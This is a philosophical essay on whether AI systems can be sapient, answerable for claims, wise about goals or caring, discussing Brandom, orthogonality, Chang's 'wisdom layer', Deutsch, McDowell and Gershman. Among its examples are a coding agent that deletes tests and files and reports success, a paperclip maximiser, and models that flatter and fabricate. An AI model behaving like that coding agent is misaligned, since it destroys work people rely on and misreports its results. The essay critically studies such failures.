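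Sparrow and Flenady have their own explanation of why machines can't be responsible. They say that we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine her feeling remorse, and that we distinguish remorse from mere irritation partly by her face and voice. If something that looked like a filing cabinet reported remorse, we couldn't make that distinction. They grant that this explanation is controversial, but say their argument works for anyone who denies machines responsibility for any reason.

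When a colleague's figures turn out to be wrong, we want her to correct them, and we may trust her less next time. Punishment and remorse have little to do with it, so a machine that couldn't suffer might still be answerable in this more modest sense. Trusting it less wouldn't be enough to make it answerable, since we also lose trust in a broken thermometer. The colleague differs because she can take the criticism and act on it.

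Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested whether a model can answer to reasons. He took one short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated it as a set of commitments. He then pressed the model to use more morally loaded terms, and told it to suppose that a study had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. Muhammad found that the model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but didn't clearly take back what it had said. One answer from one model is very little evidence. Still, this is a good kind of test, because it shows what a model does with a claim after someone objects to it.

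It can also be unclear whose commitment is withdrawn when a model takes back a claim. If Ana withdraws her claim about the ball today, she shouldn't repeat it tomorrow, but a model may withdraw a claim in one conversation and repeat it in the next if its weights haven't changed and it has no record of the exchange. The commitment could have belonged to the model, to the first conversation or to the company that runs the model.

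Sparrow and Flenady's solution is for a human to vouch for the machine. An engineer who has watched a system work reliably for years can stand behind its outputs, and must answer for them if they are wrong. They think we overlook this because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before we use it. The article that Sambrotta discusses, however, denies that a typical chatbot speaks for any identifiable person. Each position fits some cases. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, the passenger can reasonably hold the airline to it, but if a general-purpose chatbot tells someone their marriage is over, it is much harder to say who should answer for that.

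Sambrotta calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit nobody to anything. An actor who proposes marriage on stage does something similar. The article itself calls chatbots' outputs simulations of assertion. It rejects the suggestion that chatbots are partway to asserting, as young children are, because it holds that chatbots respond to a different kind of norm.

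Whether an assertion is simulated matters more for testimony than for proofs. A proof remains valid when an actor recites it, and a mathematician who checks a machine's proof has a reason to believe the theorem, whatever the machine's standing. Sparrow and Flenady's claim that machine outputs by themselves give us no reason for belief is therefore too strong. It is more plausible for testimony, such as a diagnosis that the patient can't check, because the patient relies on someone else's word and it matters whether anyone has actually vouched for the diagnosis.

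### Sapience without sentience

Ryan Simonelli, a philosopher at Wuhan University, begins from the same theory of meaning and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the abstract of "Sapience without Sentience" (2026), on PhilPeople, he treats having a concept as mastering the inferential role of an expression. He suggests that training on text is in principle enough for this. A language model could then understand what it says, and so be sapient in Brandom's sense, without feeling or perceiving anything.

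A person blind from birth offers some support. She can know that scarlet things are red, that nothing is red and green all over, and that ripe tomatoes are usually red. Few people would deny that she knows what "red" means. But she also touches tomatoes and waits at the kerb when someone tells her the light is red, so her understanding of the word doesn't depend only on sentences.

Inferentialists disagree about whether that extra contact is part of meaning. Simonelli (2025), in *How to be a hyper-inferentialist*, distinguishes two versions of the theory. "Strong" inferentialists include rules that connect sentences with perception and action, such as the rule for going from seeing a red light to saying "It's red", or from saying it to stopping. "Hyper-inferentialists" include only rules that connect sentences with other sentences. Philosophers usually classify Brandom as a strong inferentialist,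 but Simonelli argues in a 2023 paper of the same name that Brandom is really a hyper-inferentialist.

If meaning depends only on the connections between sentences, text could contain everything a learner needs, but Sellars seems to have thought meaning requires more. *A Thought Disincarnate* reads him as explaining sapience by the way perception, inference and action work together. On that reading, a model trained only on text would have mastered only inference.

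Sparrow and Flenady make the same objection using the example of a traffic light. They accept that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green, but it can't stop at a red light, and they think this bears on whether it has the concept of red at all. A driverless car does stop at red lights, though, and engineers could connect one to a language model. The objection is a good one against a model that only produces text, but it doesn't show that machines in general lack the concept.

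Brandom's own remarks give Simonelli some support. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom says that functionalism is more promising for sapience than for sentience. A belief is easier to define by its role than a pain is. In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) similarly distinguish the structure of meaning from the conscious experience of it, and argue that genuine understanding requires only the structure.

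Other philosophers think that words need a mind behind them to mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models can't plausibly have them. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, point out that Brandom instead starts with the norms of a language and explains mental content through them. They therefore think an inferentialist can stay neutral about what goes on in a model's mind. But an inferentialist must still ask whether the model is committed to the claims it outputs.

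According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue in "Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think" that thinkers are rational by nature, and that ChatGPT isn't a thinker because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in "How LLMs Might Think" that a language model might think purely by association, as someone does when the smell of chlorine brings back a childhood holiday. That could support the claim that models think, but not that they are sapient, because one idea can bring another to mind without being a reason for it.

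### Training a child and training a model

Sambrotta's account of learning to speak begins with correction. When a child points at an orange and says "red", her father says, "No, that's orange." He treats her as having made a claim that she should now correct. In Sambrotta's view, such exchanges create the norms of language, whereas training a model only adjusts it to reproduce statistical patterns. Sambrotta accepts that later training on people's feedback introduces some correction, but thinks the norms that guide the model are still statistical.

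The mathematics of that later training partly supports him. Arai and Tsugawa describe an objective that combines the reward model's score with a penalty for moving too far from where the language model started. For a single answer, the quantity to maximise comes to:

reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

Here β sets how strongly training discourages change. Suppose an answer has a reward of 2, and training has raised its probability from 0.2 to 0.8. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, which leaves 1.31. So the objective explicitly favours the model's earlier behaviour, which came largely from predicting text. The reward, however, comes from people's judgements that one answer is better than another, which are a kind of correction.

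The answers raters tend to prefer can still be wrong, so adding the raters' tendencies to the model's doesn't solve the problem raised by Wittgenstein's pupil. But this problem doesn't distinguish models from children. A child whose whole family calls whales fish will learn to call them fish, and her brain has no separate way of receiving only correct corrections.

A clearer difference lies in how the teacher treats the learner. The father expects that his daughter will one day challenge what he tells her. She might say that the fruit only looked red because of the kitchen lamp, and he might have to admit that she was right. A rater who picks the better of two answers usually doesn't treat the model as answerable for what it said, any more than she would if she were choosing between two photographs. But someone who argues with a chatbot for an hour about a tax form asks it for reasons and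 objects to them, so some people already treat models more as the father treats his daughter.

Arai and Tsugawa think feedback from people can give models a normative side, and they propose a theory on which truth, for a language model, rests on consensus. This theory fits poorly with the case against regularism, since a consensus can be mistaken. Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's philosophy and how language models work. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, takes a more promising idea from Brandom. He shifts attention from reference to commitment and accountability, because a model may refer to a city successfully and still say something false about it.

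### Can a community make a machine sapient?

If the difference lies in how people treat a learner, perhaps people could make a machine sapient by treating it as one of themselves. Some of what Brandom says suggests this. Sparrow and Flenady report his example of a man who thinks he is a good chess player. Whether he counts as one depends on the players he looks up to, and if they all refuse to recognise him, he should reconsider. Brandom holds that being a rational agent also depends on recognition, which must be mutual.

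A machine would therefore have to recognise other people's authority to correct it, as well as be recognised by them. Giving way whenever someone objects wouldn't be enough. If Ana took back her claim about the ball only because Ben frowned, she would be deferring to his mood. She recognises his authority properly when she gives up the claim because of the red lighting, and keeps it if he gives no reason against it.

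There may be positions short of full membership. Belshaw, in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, discusses an essay by the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, who rejects the view that language models only remix text without understanding it. Being in the game without playing it could be like a chatbot contributing to a meeting. The others can draw conclusions from what it says, challenge it and build on it, even if they would never blame the chatbot for getting it wrong. Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that such disputes conflate separate dimensions of meaning and agency. If so, a model could be good at inference and have little or no responsibility for what it says.

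Being recognised as sapient can't be all that makes a person sapient. Courts in slave-owning societies often refused to hear the testimony of enslaved people, who could give reasons as well as their owners could. People can also see this ability where it doesn't exist, as Weizenbaum's secretary may have done when she confided in ELIZA. If recognition were all that mattered, no fact about training could settle whether a model was sapient. Sambrotta couldn't then exclude models because they learned from statistics, and Simonelli couldn't admit them because they had mastered the right inferences.

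Brandom could reply that enslaved people recognised one another, and so gave each other standing whatever the courts said. That is a fair answer, but it does not settle the case of ELIZA. If a thousand people agreed to treat ELIZA as a colleague, it would still answer every objection by looking up a keyword. Whether their recognition was appropriate would depend on the program's abilities, such as being able to give up a claim for a good reason and remember having done so. Those abilities depend on how the program works, and in a language model they would have to come largely from training.

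## The view that wisdom judges goals and an optimiser cannot

The last capacity on the working list is judging which goals to pursue, and some writers think optimisation can never supply it. An optimiser looks for the best way to reach a given goal, while a wise person also asks whether the goal is worth reaching. On this view, a more powerful optimiser is only better at pursuing its goal, however foolish. The argument about Wittgenstein's pupil left the origin claim open, but this one, if it works, rules it out.

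### A painkiller and a tidy repository

Edward Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, begins with a patient who takes painkillers for a bad back. The pain stops, so he carries on with whatever was injuring him. In Chang's second example, a coding agent is told only to clean up a repository, the store of a project's code. It deletes the tests, rewrites the documentation, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The repository may look tidier, but the programmers have lost the tests they relied on to find out when something had broken.

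Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, thinks this agent is intelligent enough to carry out its instruction but not wise enough to know what it shouldn't destroy. In his terms, intelligence is the ability to optimise a given objective, and wisdom is the ability to decide whether to optimise it and within what limits. He deliberately uses "wisdom" narrowly and doesn't claim that a machine could have a person's moral maturity.

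He then considers an objection he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent agent needs no separate wisdom, because it will look far ahead, take account of other people and avoid irreversible losses to reach its own goals. Chang grants that smarter systems do these things better on average. His first reply is that a perfect optimiser told to maximise paperclips would turn the universe into paperclips, and this would not be a failure of intelligence. He argues that while its objective stays fixed, more optimisation doesn't give it the authority to question that objective. His second reply is the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals can vary independently.

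Chang also points out that language models still flatter their users and make things up, although they are far more capable than those of three years earlier. This shows that greater capability hasn't been enough so far, but it leaves open whether some kind of training would be.

### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

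Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, there might be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, but an agent could plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them.

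So the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from wisdom partly by definition. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Chang needs a stronger claim. To show that optimisation can't yield wisdom, he would have to show that a powerful optimiser couldn't have good goals, but the thesis implies that it could. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goals may be possible but very hard to build.

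Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for planning but not for general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why, and might stop. A machine that exceeded people in nearly every kind of thinking should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon consider several possible obstacles. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, never do so, never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. But people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so anyone who thinks a generally intelligent machine couldn't do this needs a new argument.

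This is a better defence of the intelligence-completeness thesis than the one Chang answers, because it doesn't depend on wise conduct being useful for every goal. It also makes the dispute partly verbal, since Müller and Cannon count as intelligence what Chang calls wisdom. But it doesn't show that reflection would lead a machine to better goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis for a different reason, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what it learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That could well be true of every animal, including sharks, which nobody considers wise, so learning that serves an organism's needs isn't enough for wisdom.

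### How a paperclip maximiser might change its mind

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Olle Häggström, 2021) replies to Müller and Cannon with a thought experiment. A machine that maximises paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing the two goals. Its goal is still paperclips, so it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it will nearly always keep the goal it has.

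Bostrom allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips. Bostrom also mentions a more interesting exception, an agent whose final goals include becoming the sort of agent that is moved by compassion. It would have a reason to examine its own motives and replace the callous ones, and it would still be optimising as it did so.

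The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have had the simple goal of making paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, by some deeper measure of worth. This answer protects the theory, but a goal redescribed to fit whatever the machine did later is as empty as the bottle cap's objective.

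Häggström also suggests that people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want, whereas the machine has a precise goal. His closest human example of such single-mindedness is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The addict may have no doubts about his goal, but he shows poor judgement.

### The cost, the instruction and the learned goal

The paperclip story uses one goal for three things that can come apart in a trained system. Chang's coding agent shows the difference.

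| | In the case of the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Training cost | The score that adjusted its weights, such as programmers' ratings of finished work |
| Instruction | "Clean up the repository" |
| Learned goal | Whatever it actually pursues, perhaps working code, perhaps the programmers' approval |

A system can question its instructions without questioning the cost function that shaped it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) expresses doubt that an advanced system would take a sole aim literally, and describes an exchange with a language model about an imaginary superintelligent computer told only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would consider infecting everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research, the model answered no. A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would act. But this answer can't have come from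 the instruction alone, which didn't rule out giving people tumours.

Training can also favour such questioning. Suppose one instruction in ten would destroy something valuable. An agent scores 1 for carrying out a harmless instruction, −20 for carrying out a destructive one, and 0.9 whenever it checks with the user first, because checking causes a small delay. An agent that always obeys averages −1.1, one that always checks averages 0.9, and one that checks only the destructive instructions averages 0.99. If the cost is the negative of the score, minimising it therefore favours an agent that can tell when an instruction is a bad idea.

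Chang could reply that this agent questions its instructions only to raise a score that it never questions. That is true only if the agent has learned to pursue the score itself, and it may have learned a different goal. The designer did have to decide that destruction was worth −20, so part of the agent's good judgement came from the designer, just as much of a child's early judgement comes from its parents.

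Chang concedes that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom isn't sharp. He says a system trained on human deliberation may pick up reasoning that looks wise, but worries that nothing guarantees this reasoning will hold up in unfamiliar cases or under attack. That is a good reason not to trust such a system with a repository. It doesn't show that wisdom can't come from training, since a good upbringing carries no such guarantee either.

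His remedy is a "wisdom layer" that intervenes before the system acts. It takes the original objective U and produces a revised one:

U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

H is how far ahead the system counts consequences, R is whose interests it counts, and I is which losses nobody can undo. For the repository, U might count the clutter removed, while U′ also counts next month's bugs, the other programmers and any files that have no backup. Other parts of the layer check whether the action is permissible and let people revise the layer's rules. Chang leaves the formulas and experiments to later work, but as he describes it, the layer hands the revised objective back to an optimiser and refers the hardest cases to people. Nothing in the design shows that a machine needs something other than optimisation to question a goal.

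### Deutsch's disobedient mind

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch thinks that reward is the wrong way to build a mind. Chess programs improved, he says, as their makers increasingly confined them to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it could instead refuse to play, prefer an interesting continuation to a winning one, or invent a new game. A chess program can't consider these options because its makers excluded them.

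Deutsch describes the pursuit of understanding as a search through ideas with no predetermined objective. Objectives are "ideas like any others", which the thinker invents, criticises and improves along the way. He takes this from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by guesswork and criticism. Deutsch thinks updating probabilities by Bayes' rule isn't enough, because it only adjusts or chooses among guesses that somebody has already made. He concludes that anyone who wants to create a general intelligence must give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. To show the difficulty, he imagines a school that teaches disobedience and sets an exam in it at the end of term, but a pupil who takes the exam and does well is obeying the school.

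The physicist David Deutsch says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). His description of AI fits chess programs better than it fits language models. A language model can play chess, suggest a more interesting move or make up a new game, though it usually does so because someone asked.

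Deutsch's own account of human origins raises a bigger difficulty. He calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting anywhere, and argues that selection favoured preserving cultural knowledge, with little or no reward for innovation. If he is right, a process that favoured faithful copying produced creatures who can invent their own objectives. He considers evolving a general intelligence from ape-like programs in a virtual world, but objects that if it succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history because of the suffering along the way. This is a strong objection to trying the experiment, but it doesn't suggest that the experiment would fail.

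His case is more persuasive about how a mind should live once it exists. He thinks prehistoric societies controlled people so thoroughly by reward and punishment that hardly anyone invented anything for hundreds of thousands of years. This explanation is conjecture, but it is easy to believe that someone whose every decision depends on other people's rewards will think badly. A system that learned from rewards needn't stay in that position, because its developers can stop giving it rewards.

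### Wisdom that nobody can write down

In the Aristotelian tradition, practical wisdom is wisdom about how to act. According to Jacobs (2023), its key feature is a sound grasp of what matters ethically in a situation. To acquire it, a person must train their sensibility and desires and become fluent with ethical concepts. On this account, the wise person's main skill comes before any calculation about how to reach a goal.

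McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that a kind person can tell when a situation calls for kindness. She must also notice when someone else's rights matter more than sparing a person's feelings, so she can't be fully kind without being fair. He also describes someone who misses an enjoyable party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends explains her choice only if we add that, of all the facts about the evening, she saw her friend's trouble as the one to act on.

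McDowell doubts that anyone could write down what such a person knows. He cites Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtle the code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote it. McDowell also uses Wittgenstein's example of the pupil to argue that even the rule "add 2" guides people only because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

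If McDowell is right, nobody could write a cost function that scores wise conduct correctly in every case. His account of courage adds to the difficulty. When a situation calls for courage, a brave person's other reasons silence the danger, so that it gives her no reason to run away, rather than a reason that is outweighed. A cost function could imitate this by giving danger no weight in certain situations, but its author would have to specify those situations, which McDowell thinks nobody can do.

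*Virtues and rules* offers a partial answer. If the facts of one evening give one person a reason to leave a party, they would give anyone in the same circumstances a reason to leave. So there is always a rule, though it may be very detailed, and the two sides disagree only about how detailed the rules have to be. This doesn't help an engineer who has to write the rule in advance, but it suggests that the difficulty lies in stating the rule, which a learning system doesn't have to do.

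In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998), the philosopher Paul Churchland suggests that people learn to recognise lying, cheating and betrayal in much the same way that a small artificial network learns to recognise faces. The network learns from photographs to distinguish faces from other things, men's faces from women's, and a few named people from one another. Nobody gives it a rule for what a face is. As training corrects its mistakes, similar faces come to produce similar patterns of activity inside it. Churchland names Aristotle as the original champion of this picture of moral knowledge.

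In *Rules* (2015), Churchland adds a family anecdote. A stroke left his Aunt Betty unable to form or understand a sentence, so she could no longer consult any rule. She still comforted tearful children and shared out small pastries fairly.

McDowell's argument therefore counts against written rules much more than against learning from cases. He says that pupils learn from a few examples, with some discussion of why each was the thing to do, then go on to new cases without further advice. He thinks this works because teacher and pupil share a human nature and a way of life. A machine starts with neither, although human writing may convey some of both. It could match people on thousands of familiar cases and then, like Wittgenstein's pupil at 1000, go on in a way that no person would.

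The training examples may also be labelled wrongly. Churchland warns that a narrow or skewed set of examples produces skewed moral perception, and that children in bad surroundings may learn very well but learn the wrong things. A network trained on the verdicts of a slave-owning town might learn to see an enslaved man's escape as theft. To judge the town's goals, it would have to get beyond those verdicts. Churchland thinks whole societies do this slowly, as collective experience corrects their moral categories roughly as experiments correct scientific ones. A trained system might do it too if it had learned from people who changed their minds for good reasons, and had learned how they did so as well as what they concluded.

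### Gershman's agents that choose their own goals

In *Subjective functions* (2025), the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman asks where objectives come from. He points out that people constantly invent new ones. For example, Bruce Masters had visited 46,495 pubs by 2014, according to the *Guinness Book of World Records*. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds told to fetch a pencil mostly took one within easy reach, but when the researchers suggested making a game of it, the children preferred one they had to jump for.

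Gershman proposes a rule by which an agent could choose goals for itself. Reaching the current goal brings a reward of 1, and everything else brings 0. The true value V of a goal is the discounted reward that the agent would really get by pursuing it, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of that value. The agent prefers the goal with the highest *expected prediction error*, which is the discounted sum of the reward prediction errors it will meet on the way. If the estimates stay fixed while the agent adds up the errors, the intermediate ones cancel and leave:

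U = V − V̂

Suppose the goal is one step away and gives a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so V is 0.9. The agent's estimate is 0.3 where it stands and 0.5 at the goal. Its error on the first step is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.15. On arrival it receives 1 when it expected 0.5, and discounting reduces that error of 0.5 to 0.45. The two errors add up to 0.6, which is V minus the starting estimate (0.9 − 0.3) and doesn't depend on the estimate at the goal. Once the agent has learned the true value, the sum is 0.9 − 0.9, or 0, so the goal no longer attracts it.

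A robot might face a choice like this:

| Goal | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a familiar door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Climb a wall that looks too steep | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Walk through the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch a fly that looks slow | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The robot will climb the wall until it has mastered the climb, then look for something else. If it simply maximised value, it might open the same door forever. Gershman also offers a mixed version that gives some weight to value, so that the agent still assigns some priority to things it does well. With equal weights, the wall scores 0.75 at first and still scores 0.45 once the robot has learned the wall's true value.

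The robot can't look up the true value of climbing the wall, because if it could, its estimate would already be right. So it needs some sign that it is underestimating itself, such as recent success on lower walls. Gershman says that the agent must anticipate which goals will bring good surprises, and that he hasn't yet worked the framework out as a practical algorithm.

Such an agent would choose goals, but it would judge them only by how much better than expected they are likely to turn out. It could value picking pockets as highly as climbing the wall. It would also avoid finding out that it had been too optimistic, because that discovery is a negative error. Gershman counts this in his theory's favour, since people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. The theory may well describe people correctly, but an agent built this way would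 have little intellectual humility.

### Whether choosing goals escapes optimisation

Gershman remarks that any agent of this kind can be rewritten as one with a fixed objective and a larger state. For the robot, the larger state would include its position, its current goal and its estimates. Choosing a goal would become one more action, and a single unchanging rule would set the value of each state and action. The robot would behave exactly as before. Gershman still prefers the two-level version, because an agent that has settled on a goal has far fewer possibilities to consider when planning, and because people seem to work that way.

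His remark weakens the claim that choosing goals escapes optimisation. The robot adopts and drops goals but follows one top-level rule throughout, so Chang's premise that an optimiser takes its goal as given is true only of that rule. Chang could reply that this rule is the one that matters, because the robot never questions it, but he would then have to show that people question theirs. A woman who gives up a career for her family has judged the career by something she cares about more, and she may later judge that by another standard. Nobody knows whether she has a final standard that she never questions.

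Deutsch has a better reply. Gershman's agent chooses its goals from a set that the theorist fixes in advance, whereas Deutsch's thinkers come up with goals that nobody had listed. The theorist could define the set to include every describable goal, but that wouldn't explain how the agent thought of a new one.

The rewriting doesn't establish the identity claim either, because enlarging the state until some fixed objective fits is as uninformative as Häggström's redescription of the paperclip maximiser. Gershman's own rule is more informative because he states it in advance, and it predicts that agents will lose interest in what they have mastered. But that describes a kind of curiosity, and a curious agent may be quite unwise.

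### Hume and Kant on judging ends

The question of whether anyone can judge a final goal by reason is much older than AI. Gershman quotes David Hume's remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Bostrom explains that Hume thought beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. On this view, a person can still criticise a goal because it rests on a mistake, or because it conflicts with something she wants more. For example, a student who wants to become a lighthouse keeper because she loves company can learn that the job is solitary. But if we keep asking why she wants company, she will eventually have no further reason to give.

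If Hume is right, judging goals consists of checking the facts and comparing desires. An optimiser could do both, at least where the desires can be compared. Chang and Deutsch would then be asking machines to do something that no human can do either.

Immanuel Kant held that reason can make demands on us whatever we want. Suppose a man who needs money considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. He couldn't will that everyone in need should do the same, because nobody would then believe such promises. He therefore has a reason, independent of his desires, to drop the plan. McDowell agrees that moral reasons don't depend on our desires, but he doesn't derive them from a general principle. In *Categorical Moral Requirements*, Bakhurst (2022) defends McDowell against the objection that such reasons are incomplete without Kant's appeal to pure practical reason.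 In Bakhurst's view, ordinary moral reasons need no further grounding, so a friend's trouble can be reason enough to leave a party.

If Kant or McDowell is right, an agent could satisfy its own objective perfectly and still have a goal that it ought to give up, so the identity claim fails here, as it did for the bad argument about roses. This doesn't refute the origin claim, because people who can see that a false promise is wrong, or that a friend needs comfort, acquired that ability through evolution and upbringing, and nothing in McDowell's or Bakhurst's account shows that a machine couldn't acquire it through training. Bostrom's distinction still matters to anyone who tries to train such a machine, because an agent could plan superbly without this ability, so a developer who rewards only good planning has little reason to expect it.

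## The view that judgement needs something at stake

The woman in McDowell's example misses a party to comfort a friend because her friend matters to her. Some philosophers think nothing matters to a computer, so it could calculate the consequences of missing the party but couldn't judge whether to go. They disagree about what has to be at stake. For some it is getting things right, and for others it is the thinker's own life.

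### The box in the pen

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that people are involved in the world before they theorise about it. A carpenter busy with a hammer hardly notices it, and she looks at it as an object only when it breaks. Heidegger called this concerned involvement Care. He also connected Care with death, because it matters which possibilities people take up when they know their time is limited.

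Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, used Heidegger's ideas to criticise early AI programs, which followed explicit rules. As Shakeri (2026) explains in *The Metaphysics We Train*, Dreyfus thought that people go straight to what is relevant because they already grasp their situation, rather than checking possibilities one after another.

The philosopher John Haugeland, whom Dreyfus inspired, illustrates the problem in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Costas Pagondiotis (2006). Suppose a program has to translate "The box was in the pen." A human translator knows that a box won't fit inside a fountain pen, so the pen must be a playpen. The program could store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it would also have to work out that size matters here. If the sentence before was "They never found the microfilm," the box might be tiny and the pen a fountain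 pen. AI researchers struggled with this problem for a generation.

Shakeri, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, grants that today's language models seem to have solved the practical problem of picking out relevant facts. That counts against Dreyfus, since the models have no life in which those facts matter. Shakeri concludes that a machine can calculate relevance without caring about it, but that its lack of care still shows in its inability to question what it is doing.

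### Giving a damn

Haugeland's best-known complaint, which Epoché Magazine (2023) quotes, is that "Computers don't give a damn." In the interview he uses science to explain it. Scientists make claims that an experiment could contradict. Someone who didn't care whether theory and observation agreed couldn't be a scientist, because she would have no reason to resolve a conflict between them. A scientist can usually resolve one by finding a mistake in the experiment or adjusting the theory. When that fails, she needs a deeper kind of responsibility, which is to face the possibility of giving up the theory she has built her career on.

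Haugeland finds the same capacity in people who can tell what they ought to do from what they are told to do. He is confident that computers can't do this because, he says, people can refuse to follow a rule, but a machine can't refuse to execute whatever program has the highest priority. Haugeland replies to Searle's Chinese room by looking at the whole system and not only at the processor, and the same reply can be made to his own argument. A processor that can't refuse an instruction might be part of a system that can refuse an order, just as a person can refuse an order although none of her neurons can.

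The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement. The abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment* describes reckoning as the calculative rationality that computers excel at, in deep learning as well as in older rule-following programs. Judgement, according to the University of Toronto's page on his 2019 book, is dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Philosophy Now's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, says he thinks the barrier to judgement in computers lies in how algorithms engage with the world. He doesn't think faster computers will overcome it.

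A dispassionate judge should care a great deal about reaching a just verdict but have nothing personal to gain from it. If she owns shares in one of the companies before her, she has to step aside, because her interest in the result could distort her verdict. Haugeland's scientist is in a similar position. If judgement needs only this kind of commitment, a machine wouldn't need a life to lose in order to judge, but it would need to be committed to something.

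### Fear of the cliff

Shakeri's version of the argument requires more, concluding that a model cannot care unless it can "rot". People fear a cliff because they can die, whereas a machine's estimate of the danger is an arbitrary number that it has learned. An agent trained by reward "dies" when an episode ends and then starts again, so it effectively has infinite lives. Shakeri thinks this explains some familiar failures. A medical system told to cut costs might deny care to the most expensive patients without feeling the discomfort that could make a person stop. Shakeri acknowledges that human institutions do such things too, but a manager who schedules her staff by algorithm can at least feel that something is wrong.

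Shakeri argues that designers discount future rewards to keep the sum finite, not to represent mortality. But discounting can also represent mortality. Take the squirrel that buries a nut worth 3 to eat ten steps later. Suppose it doesn't discount but has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step. The probability that it will be alive to eat the nut is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the nut is worth about 1.05 to it now. This is the same as the nut's value to the squirrel that multiplied rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. A designer can therefore give an agent the choices of a mortal creature by discounting its rewards. Shakeri's argument has to be that a real death matters in some way that doesn't show in those choices.

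Shakeri considers the objection that living things minimise a cost too, if Friston is right about free energy. Shakeri replies that a zebra does so as part of staying alive, while an AI system minimises its loss "as its entire being". This is a poor description of a trained language model, which usually isn't minimising its training loss when somebody uses it and may have learned to pursue something else.

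Natural selection, which produced the zebra's fear, also involves no more concern for zebras than minimising a loss does. It preserved a fear of lions because zebras without it left fewer descendants, and it would have preserved a fear of daisies if that had had the same effect. Shakeri could fairly answer that the zebra still has something to lose, whatever produced its fear. But that answer relies on a difference between the zebra and the computer, and calling the computer's number arbitrary doesn't support it.

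### Patients who reason well and decide badly

Some people with brain damage provide evidence that intelligence isn't enough for good decisions. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalls reading about a man who had lost all emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man was articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotion works as "some kind of a value function thing", like a chess program's running estimate of how the game is going.

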